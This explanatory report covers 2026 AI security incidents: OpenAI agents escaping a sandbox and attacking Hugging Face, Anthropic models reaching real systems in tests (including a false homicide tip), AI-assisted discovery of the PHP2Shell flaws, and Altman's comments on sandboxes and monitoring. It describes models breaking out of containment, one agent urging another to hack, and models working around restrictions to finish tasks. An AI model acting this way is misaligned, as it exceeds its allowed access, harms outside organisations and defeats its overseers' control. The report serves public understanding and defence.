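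Hugging Face also wanted more information, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro. At a press round table on July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident because the investigation was still under way, Fortune (2026) reported. Later, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he and the interviewer debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the break-in (Thompson, 2026). In its written defence, OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. But it concedes that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

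Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts, at the other extreme from the sceptics, argued that the break-in showed OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The article, whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, calls it the first publicly known attack that an autonomous system of AI agents designed and carried out. OpenAI was more cautious about the rating, saying in August that its forthcoming Astra models "may" have critical cyber capabilities, and it applied the strictest monitoring to them.

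### Green's question about sandboxing

Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins University cryptographer who tries to avoid working on AI, discussed the general problem on September 30 in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He describes the essay as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments.

He sharply criticizes OpenAI's handling of the incident. He writes that an internal team saw the message board in May and did nothing, and that in July OpenAI rebuilt the crashed service without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. This strengthens the case against the sandbox, because a model doesn't need exceptional skill to exploit a known flaw with a catalogue number, and the owner can fix it just by installing the patch.

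Green also thinks the known incidents may be a small part of the total, since outside investigators kept finding traces of agent activity on public websites. The problem continued after OpenAI introduced its new controls. An agent found another way to communicate with the outside and contacted a remote chatbot, but this time OpenAI noticed. It paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model the week before Green's essay appeared.

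People who expect better sandboxes to solve the problem can argue that engineers understand why OpenAI's failed. A test computer with no network connection, no shared services and current patches would have blocked the route to Hugging Face. But developers want agents to install software, read web pages and work with other programs, and each of these requires access to something outside the sandbox. A model that can find unknown flaws may find one in the program that controls that access.

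OpenAI concluded that safety shouldn't depend on any single control. Its technical report calls for separate measures to prevent an escape, detect it and limit the damage, and for training models to stop when a task is impossible. Anthropic took a similar approach. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model probing its test environment or unexpectedly getting online, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Both companies are planning for sandboxes that sometimes fail. A sound sandbox is still useful, because a monitor has more time to catch an agent that must get through several barriers.

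### Access by mistake and access on purpose

Green mentions Anthropic's incidents as similar to OpenAI's, but the models got online in different ways. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it.

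Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 test records. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The same partner had built all four tests. In each, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

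That false statement only partly excuses the models. When Anthropic changed one record to make it clearer that the targets were real, its model Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. The behaviour was otherwise milder than in OpenAI's case. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise and did not hide its actions. In some cases the model tried to stop the task.

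The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice in cyber tests. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on August 4 and has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

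Anthropic described more such cases on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data without the required payment or access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic informed each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the incidents it had reported in July and September.

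The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, inexpensive models. On July 18 an automated test had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, it sent in a tip that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred creating accounts and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms.

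The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that nobody had passed it on to investigators. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families", the department said in a statement quoted by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The incident resulted from open access and incomplete instructions. Submitting a web form takes no hacking skill, so the incident isn't evidence that models have become powerful enough to defeat their sandboxes.

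Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not otherwise finish a task. OpenAI had found the same tendency in the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Persistence makes every kind of access riskier, but the remedy depends on how the model got online. A developer can fix a misconfigured test by checking its connections, and can withdraw access it granted on purpose. Confining a model that finds unknown flaws in the sandbox is much harder. Only two of these episodes clearly involved such flaws: the April test of Mythos Preview, in which researchers had asked the model to escape, and the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic searched recent internal tests of unreleased models that had run in its own sandbox software. It found configuration mistakes that models had used, but no case in which a model had broken through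 to outside systems.

In October Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The same step would have prevented the false murder tip but would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's sandbox was already meant to be offline.

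## The PHP flaws of 21 October 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July attack on Hugging Face, also helped researchers find the two PHP flaws that alarmed website operators in October. Security firms call the flaws PHP2Shell.

PHP is both a language and the software that runs programs written in it. These programs usually run on a website's server, where they might look up an online shop's products and assemble the page a visitor has opened. WordPress, the publishing system behind roughly 40% of all websites, and Wikipedia both run on PHP. *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) distinguishes the core PHP system, which sites share, from the scripts that each site's developers write. The October flaws were in the core, so a site could be exposed even if its developers had made no mistakes.

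Almost every report of the flaws mentioned that PHP runs about 70% of websites. The survey service W3Techs put the figure at 69.2% on October 30, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026). That is a share of the sites whose server-side language W3Techs could identify, and it doesn't show how many sites ran an affected version or how many an attacker could have broken into. Headlines about "70% of the internet" were therefore overstated. On the day of the patch, the security company Palo Alto Networks made a more direct estimate, identifying 22.6 million "potentially vulnerable" instances of PHP (Forlini, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, 2026).

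### What the flaws allowed

Either flaw could let an attacker run programs on a web server without a password. Sabin (2026) explains in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that the attacker could then take over the site, change it or steal information from it. Visitors didn't need to install anything on their own computers, but their data could be stolen from a site that held it.

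The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that an attack worked only "under the right conditions". PHP's developers judged the risk highest where PHP runs inside the Apache web server. The security firm Wiz showed that attacks could succeed only against vulnerable configurations of WordPress and two similar systems, Drupal and Joomla.

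Both flaws are mistakes in how PHP manages memory and handles errors. Because they are in software, they support Altman's general warning about what AI can find but not his claim about hardware.

### Twelve days from audit to report

People had known about part of the problem for years. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Calif, traces the idea to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a related flaw in PHP and thought his exploit too dangerous to publish. In 2020 somebody reported a seemingly harmless bug in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory, and little came of it.

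The bug came up again in 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing something the auditors had reported, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of what became CVE-2026-109618, one of the two October flaws. The security team suspected it might be exploitable but found no way to exploit it.

The team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, and its few experts on PHP's core had other work. The repair stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure". The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

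In 2026 OpenAI invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, its programme to fund security audits of important software. Calif chose PHP and started on July 30. Its researcher Ryan Austin knew Esser's work and used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for something similar. Within days Calif had the parts of an attack on WordPress. It then looked for better versions and found two that worked reliably. On August 11, Austin reported an attack that did not depend on any particular website's code.

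OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day. The Foundation calls this report independent, although OpenAI was also paying for Calif's audit. Wiz reported further ways to attack on August 24, and OpenAI reported more on September 18. According to Constantin, Wiz used its own tool, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether AI found the flaws

OpenAI wrote on X that its models "helped researchers" discover the flaws, but in a longer statement, which Scribner (2026) quotes in *Black October*, it said "frontier AI" found them before attackers did. Calif gives the models less credit. It says it used only generally available models, with no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more. "No model is simply capable of unearthing 'all bugs' with simple prompts," it wrote, adding "At least for now."

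"Helped find" is the better description of the August work, but even that needs qualifying for CVE-2026-109618, because a person had noticed the underlying bug in 2024. Austin and the model proved that an attacker could use it. This was important because the lack of such proof was one reason the repair had stalled. The published accounts give less of the second flaw's history.

The models still contributed substantially. Popular AI describes them working through failed tests and proposing the next experiment, which made it easier to pursue routes that had been hard to prove. Wiz also used them to adapt exploits and check patches. But Austin's decisions about where to look seem to have been important. The Foundation had already scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and Calif believed that every major lab had run extensive AI-assisted audits of it. The Foundation's account doesn't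 mention a working attack from any of those searches.

A claim from Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software, suggests that less expertise might have been enough by October. Eric L. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, summarises the account of Dan Lorenc, the company's chief executive. On Friday, October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Lorenc says the company found the same issue that night with its own tools and a leading AI model, which it simply asked to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched. Lorenc also says building an exploit took little effort.

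If that is right, someone outside the original group rebuilt the attack with AI five days before the patch came out. The tip must have helped, though, because a searcher who knows that a serious flaw exists has a reason to keep going after early failures and to take odd results seriously. Lorenc was also defending a disputed decision, and his case was stronger if the flaw was easy to find. His account is a reason to worry that even a small leak can give a flaw away, but it isn't a clean test of what a model can find without a tip.

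The PHP case is relevant to hardware in one way, because chipmakers also tolerate weaknesses that look too difficult to exploit, as Intel did with the MIT researchers' Spectre finding in August. If AI makes it riskier to postpone fixing "theoretical" flaws, that applies to chips as well. But PHP is much easier to study than a processor, so the speed of Calif's work is a poor guide to how fast a model would find flaws in a chip.

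### The leak and the early release

From August 11, the repair was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation. Close to 100 suppliers eventually joined the secret preparations, so the largest web hosts could have fixed versions ready before attackers learned what to look for. PHP's developers planned to publish on Thursday, October 22, at 14:00 UTC.

Someone else may already have known about PHP2Shell. On October 17, one of Amazon's decoy servers, which exist to attract attackers, recorded what looked like an attempt to use it. Amazon could not establish how the attacker had learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. OpenAI's belief that AI found the flaw before attackers did may still be true, since Calif's report came more than two months before the attempt, but the attempt shows that the defenders' lead was running out.

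News of the two flaws leaked on Tuesday, October 20, when their CVE numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC. The leak included a wrong severity score and a wrong release time, but no technical details. The forum user who started it later said they had not known of any restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video demonstrating an attack, and copies spread after it took the video down.

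At 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, Chainguard released software containing the fixes, about six hours before everyone else. Attackers could then compare the repaired version with an old one while other suppliers were still preparing their own. The Foundation complained that the early release "disregarded weeks of work by many parties".

Lorenc defends the early release by saying that several security companies in the group had confirmed exploits in the wild by Tuesday night, and that disclosure guidelines allow an early release in that case. He says he notified the group immediately. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing, and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. The Foundation says the security team didn't know of any attackers with a working exploit at the time of release. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that someone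 is always probing, so probing can't be enough to end an embargo. Amazon's record gives Lorenc some support because it shows that attacks of some kind had begun, but it doesn't show that any had succeeded. The six-hour head start for Chainguard's users was a small gain compared with the risk to everyone else's.

### October 21 on the web

Many operators went offline rather than wait for the patch. CERT-EU, which handles computer emergencies for EU institutions, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both advised organisations to take systems offline, and some Dutch and Finnish government agencies did. The Internet Archive, the forum 4chan, some Wikipedia services and services at Japanese banks also went down for a time. Scribner counts dozens of sites worldwide that briefly went offline.

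PHP's security team released the updates at 13:40 UTC, according to a joint statement from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reported in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). WordPress told site owners about them four minutes later in *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026). The FBI's cyber division, the US National Security Agency and Japan's prime minister urged organisations to update. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in an alert that it had not observed any exploitation.

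CISA also told organisations to list every copy of PHP they had, including copies built into other products, starting with those that face the internet. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had been installed.

### The attacks that followed

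*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began trying to exploit the flaws in large numbers shortly after the patches came out. By October 22, Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for millions of websites, had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity office, thought the flaws were harder to exploit than expected. On the day of the release, one startup owner claimed that hackers had used the bug to steal source code and leak legal documents, but Forlini treats this as an allegation.

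Better evidence came a week later, on October 28, when Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, which organisations use to keep attackers out. The targets were in four countries and included a network linked to the US government. Dream Research, a security firm, put the total at 25 firewalls and management servers, which may be a different count of the same machines.

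The firewalls were Palo Alto Networks products whose owners had left the management pages reachable from the internet. On October 29 the company's research team, Unit 42, confirmed that attackers were exploiting the firewalls and said it had verified the attackers' tools and Dream's results. This makes the report more convincing, since a firewall maker has little to gain from admitting that hackers are breaking into its products. The attacks also show why CISA had asked about copies of PHP inside other products, since a company that checked only its websites would have missed the copies in its firewalls.

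Dream found AI tools set up on the attackers' computers but had no direct evidence that the attackers had used them to write the exploit or the programs they ran afterwards. It's therefore unclear from this campaign whether AI helped attackers catch up.

Many specialists expected a wave of mass break-ins, but it had not come by the end of October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports confirmed exploitation but no mass attacks. Whittaker (2026) had also expected a wave. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, he gives some of the credit to the suppliers, who mostly kept the secret, and some to luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. That difficulty may not protect sites for long if AI keeps making such exploits easier to write. For most of the sites that went offline on October 21, the only known harm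 was the downtime their owners had chosen.

### Patching, and the people who do it

Nobody appears to have published a dated figure for the share of PHP servers that had installed the fix. Arghire reported on October 22 that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, and Whittaker wrote on October 30 that the flaws still threatened millions of unpatched websites and servers. The official patches covered only the four most recent series, 8.2 to 8.5. Owners of servers running an older series had to upgrade, which can break an old website, or hope that a supplier had adapted the patch.

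*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the emergency, describes a backlog among the small group of volunteers and paid contractors who write these patches. Since July 1 they had published 15 CVEs and closed 106 other reports that were duplicates, impossible to reproduce or not vulnerabilities. AI has made reports much easier to write, but ruling out a bogus one takes as long as confirming a real one.

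The team also uses AI. OpenAI gave the team access to Daybreak Red, a service restricted to approved defenders, which helps check claims and group reports that have the same cause. A person still decides every case and writes or reviews every patch. During the PHP2Shell repair, some team members worked through weekends and around the clock. When the release moved forward, a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the packages that many operators would install.

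Limited funding is part of the problem. The Foundation received $730,534 in contributions in 2025 and spent about $139,000 more than that, though it describes its reserves as healthy. It had 11 developers under contract at the end of the year. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models for defenders who lack resources. Such access would not have solved the PHP team's problem in 2024, when it had several possible fixes but too few people to choose one and implement it. The Foundation has since hired more people for security work, including Daubois in July.

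Two days after the October patch was released, someone publicly disclosed another remote code execution flaw in PHP, CVE-2026-115560. It was a zero-day, and operators waited almost four weeks for a fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On November 19, PHP's developers released patches for seven critical flaws. One of the seven existed because the PHP2Shell repair had been incomplete, so even operators who had updated promptly in October had to update again (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Operators on PHP 8.2 will soon need to move to a newer series, because the project stops issuing security fixes for 8.2 after December 31.

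## What Altman said in late October 2026

Two days after PHP's developers released the October patches, Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported on a talk Altman had given to graduate students at Stanford's business school. EconoTimes covered the same talk on October 25. Altman's other appearance was an interview on Cheeky Pint, the podcast of John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The interview opened with the PHP flaws, but neither article about the Stanford talk quotes Altman on PHP or gives the date of the talk.

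### The remark about hardware

Neither article about the Stanford talk quotes Altman as saying that models are already finding "insane" hardware-level bugs that nobody expected, as a strong version of his warning claims. Dellinger doesn't mention hardware, and EconoTimes only paraphrases Altman as saying that models "could surface hardware weaknesses". Both articles are short and quote only a few sentences, so Altman may have put it more strongly at the talk.

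Altman did use the word "insane" on the podcast, but he was talking about a plan to rebuild every layer of software. In Cheeky Pint's transcript, he says the plan "would have seemed insane two years ago", meaning that AI had made it more realistic.

Altman's podcast remark about hardware is conditional. In 虎嗅网's Chinese version, he says that many security experts no longer trust their threat models, the assumptions they make about what an attacker can do. One such assumption is that hardware is hard to exploit. He says existing defences can still work if that remains true. But nobody knows what would happen, he says, if AI began to use physics that people don't fully understand to find new flaws deep in the hardware.

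The Chinese version is an edited translation, so it can't establish Altman's exact words. Where it overlaps with the English transcript, it tends to make him sound more certain than he was. He told Collison "I kind of think that's what's going to happen" about redesigned systems, but in the translation he calls the change inevitable. The editor is therefore unlikely to have added the "if" to the hardware remark.

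On this evidence, Altman was saying that models may find hardware flaws. Few processor researchers would object to that, after twelve years of finding such flaws themselves. A claim that models are already finding them would be much bolder, and people could reasonably ask for an example, but Altman gives none in any of these accounts. He doesn't name a product or a chipmaker, or say how many flaws there are. He also doesn't say whether he means silicon, microcode or firmware, although his mention of physics suggests silicon.

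OpenAI might have an example that it can't discuss. Under coordinated disclosure, it would have to keep an unpatched chip flaw secret. The MIT researchers who attacked AMD's Spectre defence, for example, waited six months before publishing. The lack of an example therefore isn't evidence that no such flaw exists, but it means outsiders can't check Altman's claim.

### Why he no longer expects to patch every bug

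At Stanford, Altman said he no longer thought "we're going to be able to just patch all the bugs". Dellinger gives two reasons: the models keep improving, and the organisations attackers are likely to target have reacted too slowly. Altman cited the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in April as an example. People "definitely patched some bugs", he said, but most leaders of organisations had since "somewhat moved on", while "the models have kept going".

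Altman argues that a round of patching deals only with the flaws that current models can find. PHP's experience partly supports him. The PHP Foundation had scanned the code with a Mythos model earlier in the year, but in August a researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol still proved that an attacker could take over a server. However, the researcher also knew where to look, so the better model wasn't the only difference.

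Collison asked on the podcast why finding the PHP bugs had taken so long, and clarified that he meant the past year rather than the 20 years. Altman answered that the models had improved quickly and that people "just hadn't really used them to go look at everything out there". The internet contains a lot of code, and he expects the search to uncover "many more serious vulnerabilities than we expect".

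That explanation probably fits neglected software better than it fits PHP. PHP's security team had suspected one of the two flaws since 2024 but could not prove it was dangerous or agree on a fix. More searching would not have settled the disagreement and would have given the same few people more reports to read.

Altman told the Stanford audience that defenders would have to "completely switch the defense model" and use AI for "a new kind of defense shield". Neither article explains what the shield would be, but he was more specific on the podcast. When Collison suggested that changing the basic design of systems would be a longer-lasting fix than patching bugs one at a time, Altman replied, "That seems to me what needs to happen." He thinks AI makes a job that large feasible, and he mentioned startups that already plan to build a new kind of internet or application on the assumption that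 models will keep getting smarter.

Collison then asked whether people should rewrite PHP software in Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors, or upgrade PHP itself. Altman talked instead about rethinking routers, operating systems and applications from the ground up, and said "now maybe soon you can" write that much new code.

A new design can eliminate a whole class of mistakes at once, perhaps including the memory errors behind the PHP flaws. But Altman's list doesn't include the processor, so his plan wouldn't fix any hardware flaws of the kind he warned about. A rewritten operating system would still run on chips vulnerable to Spectre and would still need the same slow workarounds. Owners would also have to adopt the new systems, and many haven't even moved to a supported version of PHP.

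He was fairly positive about how defenders had handled the PHP emergency. In 虎嗅网's version, he says the first day went much better than his worst expectations, but he isn't ready to declare victory because more trouble could follow. News of the compromised firewalls had come out the day before the episode, which suggests he was right to be careful.

### Sandboxes that work "to a point"

Collison had noticed that people at OpenAI and similar organisations were pessimistic about confining models. He had assumed that, with enough effort, engineers could build the equivalent of a maximum-security prison. According to 虎嗅网, Altman replied that today's sandboxes could be much better and that building stricter ones is now a central task. He had doubts about confining a hypothetical AI a million times smarter than the best human security expert, especially if it could discover science that people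 don't yet understand. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, quotes him in English as saying that sandboxes work only "to a point" against AI far smarter than people.

Altman didn't say that current models can get out of a well-designed sandbox, though the attack on Hugging Face in July showed that they can get out of a badly designed one. Nobody has a scale that could show a system to be "a million times smarter." The thought experiment makes it hard to believe in a perfect sandbox, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a good one will hold next year's model.

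When Collison suggested that models could help build the sandboxes, Altman described a series of defences for increasingly capable AI. He said sandboxes are useful for a while. After that, developers can also monitor a model by reading its chain of thought and by examining its activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works, for signs of deception. Eventually they would need great confidence that the model is aligned. He described an aligned model as one that carries out its operator's real intentions and always keeps people in control of the future.

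Altman said a fully aligned model could help build a stronger sandbox, but its developers would have to trust it completely before believing that the sandbox would stay ahead of the model's own ability to escape. This is somewhat circular, because anyone who trusted a model that much would have little reason to sandbox it, although they might use it to build a sandbox for a model they trusted less.

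Collison also asked whether developers could give models competing incentives so that they would watch one another. Altman called this promising and guessed that teams of agents might behave differently from single agents on safety. The July incident gives reason for both hope and worry, because one agent refused to join the hacking while another went ahead when a fellow agent prompted it. But those agents all had similar tasks, so the incident didn't test Collison's idea of giving the watcher a reason to object.

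Monitoring, the middle stage of Altman's plan, also works only if a company turns it on. Dellinger points out that OpenAI had urged the rest of the industry to make chain-of-thought monitoring standard but had not used it in its own training sessions before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether cyber training was a mistake

Collison asked Altman: "In retrospect, was the cyber RL a mistake?" RL is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused after the July attack. Collison's point was that developers had trained the models to hack, so the skill wasn't simply a by-product of the models becoming more capable. He compared the situation to a Saturday Night Live joke in which the speakers "urge you, to urge us to stop".

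Altman agreed that the joke was funny because it was true, and he voiced the public's objection: "But, who asked for this?" He also argued that the AI industry has failed to explain why the technology's benefits justify its dangers. People hear that AI may someday cure cancer, but also that they will lose their jobs and any control over their future.

According to 虎嗅网, Altman added that the industry's story seems to require a surveillance state to keep everyone safe, which he called a terrible sales pitch. He said he was proud that OpenAI releases its technology gradually and puts it in ordinary people's hands, though this approach is unpopular among AI safety specialists. Collison took this to mean releasing advanced models to the world instead of keeping them inside government. Altman agreed, provided the release is safe, and warned against letting a large gap grow between what AI can do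 and what the public can use.

He never says whether the training was a mistake. His defence of gradual release doesn't resolve that question, because OpenAI could release models gradually without first training them to attack software. He could have answered better by citing the PHP case, in which a researcher used a model that was good at exploits to produce the proof that restarted the stalled repair. A model without knowledge of attacks would have been less useful to the defenders. Collison's question is still fair, because another copy of the same model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

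### His warnings since July

Altman said his concern about sandboxes began with that attack. He discussed it in late July on Invest Like the Best, a podcast hosted by the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy. Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026), from the same Chinese site under its romanised name, gives an edited translation. After Altman said that rivals copying the abilities of OpenAI's models was not among his ten greatest worries, O'Shaughnessy asked what was, and Altman described the attack.

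He said it was the first time he had felt the seriousness of a safety incident so directly, and he was surprised that more people hadn't felt the same. OpenAI had paused training and needed to learn how to protect a sandbox from a model that can combine several zero-days. He thought that in the longer term developers might have to adjust the pace of AI so that society had time to strengthen its defences. They would have to do so without seeming to write regulations for their own benefit or collude with one another.

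In July, Altman described a single unreleased model that broke out, stole the answers to its test and scored very well. OpenAI's August report also disclosed a second model, many agents and warnings that staff had received since May. Altman spoke before the investigation had finished, so some errors were to be expected, but his account was more favorable to the company than the full record.

By September he was talking more about what would come next. *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying at a G20 summit on innovation in North Carolina that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that progress on alignment and safety would determine OpenAI's pace from then on. But he didn't want to be "too doomer", and said AI had "gone better than people thought it was going to go". He based his call for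 caution on the speed of progress and warned against reading too much into the Hugging Face incident alone.

Less than two weeks later, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said the escape was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He argued that the company should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it, monitor it and rely on it to follow human intentions. This standard is stricter than requiring a good sandbox because it applies before training begins. It is also consistent with his October comment to Collison that sandboxes are only the first stage.

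In early October, Politico asked Altman whether he knew of any other rogue behaviour by OpenAI's models. He replied, "We are in the process of disclosing more incidents" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). He said he knew of none as severe as those already public. By then, those included models reaching Australian government websites and trying to break into a US Department of Education site.

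Some of the undisclosed cases involved security flaws. Altman said OpenAI gives the affected organisations time to fix these and often lets them decide when to go public. He argued that many companies would not report a model for merely logging in with a password posted on the web or using a well-known flaw that most sites had already fixed. He said OpenAI was being thorough because he saw such cases as "a sign of things to come". They are a reason to improve monitoring, but a model doesn't need to be unusually capable to use a published password or an old flaw.

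### How the two warnings fit together

The hardware and sandbox warnings form one argument. Sandboxes depend on hardware, so as models get better at finding hardware flaws, developers can rely less on any sandbox.

Altman doesn't lay out the argument this way in the published accounts. But on the podcast, he mentioned his worry about unfamiliar physics just before Collison asked about sandboxes, and in his answer Altman returned to science that people don't yet understand.

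VUSec's September attack already supports the premise that sandboxes depend on hardware. Altman hasn't provided the evidence needed to show that models can find hardware flaws. A useful example would show where the flaw was, how much of the work the model did, and whether specialists already knew about that kind of flaw.

The flaw would also have to be usable from inside a sandbox. The MIT researchers restarted their AMD machine after every attempt, which a confined model could hardly do without losing its progress or attracting attention. It might instead use a flaw that somebody had already found outside the sandbox. Even then, many processor attacks only read memory, and only a few bytes per second. That can expose a password or an encryption key, but the model would still have to find somewhere to use it. Rowhammer is more direct because it changes memory. In either case, the model would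 have to get past any barrier that doesn't depend on the processor, such as the lack of a network connection.

Either warning could be true without the other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their sandboxes mainly through flaws in ordinary software, so sandboxes can fail even if models never find a chip flaw. A chip flaw found by AI would be serious for cloud companies, whose customers share processors, even if every AI developer had an excellent sandbox.

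### What Altman is in a position to know

Altman's company has models that outsiders can't examine, and he can learn about security flaws long before the public does. OpenAI reported the PHP problem on August 11, ten weeks before the patches came out. If its models had found a serious chip flaw in September, he might well have known in October and been unable to discuss it. OpenAI has also produced its own chip, as Constantin notes, so Altman presumably has colleagues who can tell him how realistic the danger is.

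On the podcast, however, he attributes the hardware worry to security experts and doesn't describe anything OpenAI has found. He probably talks to very good experts, but his summary of their fears is weaker evidence than a description of a result.

He also has a commercial interest. OpenAI sells models that companies can use to find and repair flaws, so a "defense shield" made of AI would bring it more business. Dellinger compares this to an arms dealer selling to both sides of a conflict, and adds that Altman may have understated the danger earlier because he is working towards an initial public offering, the first sale of OpenAI's shares to the public. In August, when Altman and other AI companies called for a public effort against AI hacking, AppleInsider's *Sam Altman needs to put up or shut up about AI hacking* (2026) argued that those companies had enabled the problem themselves. In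 an earlier interview quoted by Search Engine Journal, Altman said he expected AI to be "a big deal for cyber attacks" and also that "you can use it to secure systems".

OpenAI's interest in selling models is a stronger reason to doubt Altman's remedy than to doubt the danger. PHP's maintainers, who don't need to sell models, have confirmed that AI-assisted researchers found critical flaws. OpenAI also can't sell replacements for faulty processors, and alarming the public may lead to regulation that delays its products. But a warning about hardware also makes its models sound powerful, and Altman risks little by giving it while nobody can check it.

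His criticism of other organisations is less convincing. At Stanford he complained that leaders had not taken the problem seriously, but OpenAI had been slow itself. Dellinger cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI knew its agents had escaped and patched the flaw they had used, but the agents then escaped again and attacked Hugging Face.

Altman is most credible when he says today's sandboxes could be much better. He knows OpenAI's sandboxes firsthand, and the admission is unflattering to the company. His hardware warning has neither advantage, so it needs support from a chipmaker or researchers who can describe an actual flaw.

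## Flaws below the operating system that AI is publicly known to have found

Google and Anthropic have each described an actual flaw that their models found below the operating system. It is in EDK II, the code on which most server makers build their firmware, and the project that maintains EDK II has confirmed it. But firmware is still software, and a flaw in the layers beneath it would fit Altman's warning better. There is less published evidence of AI finding flaws in those layers.

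### The flaw in EDK II

The TianoCore project maintains EDK II, open-source code for UEFI firmware. Firmware suppliers such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix adapt the code, and server makers use the result in their products, so one mistake in EDK II can reach machines from many companies. According to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), which quotes a report by Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, Microsoft's hardened version of EDK II also contained the vulnerable component.

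The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network instead of from its own disk. Companies use network booting to set up or reinstall many servers at once. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that an attacker who can reach a machine while it boots this way could run a program on it without a password. TianoCore rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10, slightly higher than the October PHP flaws, which were rated 9.2.

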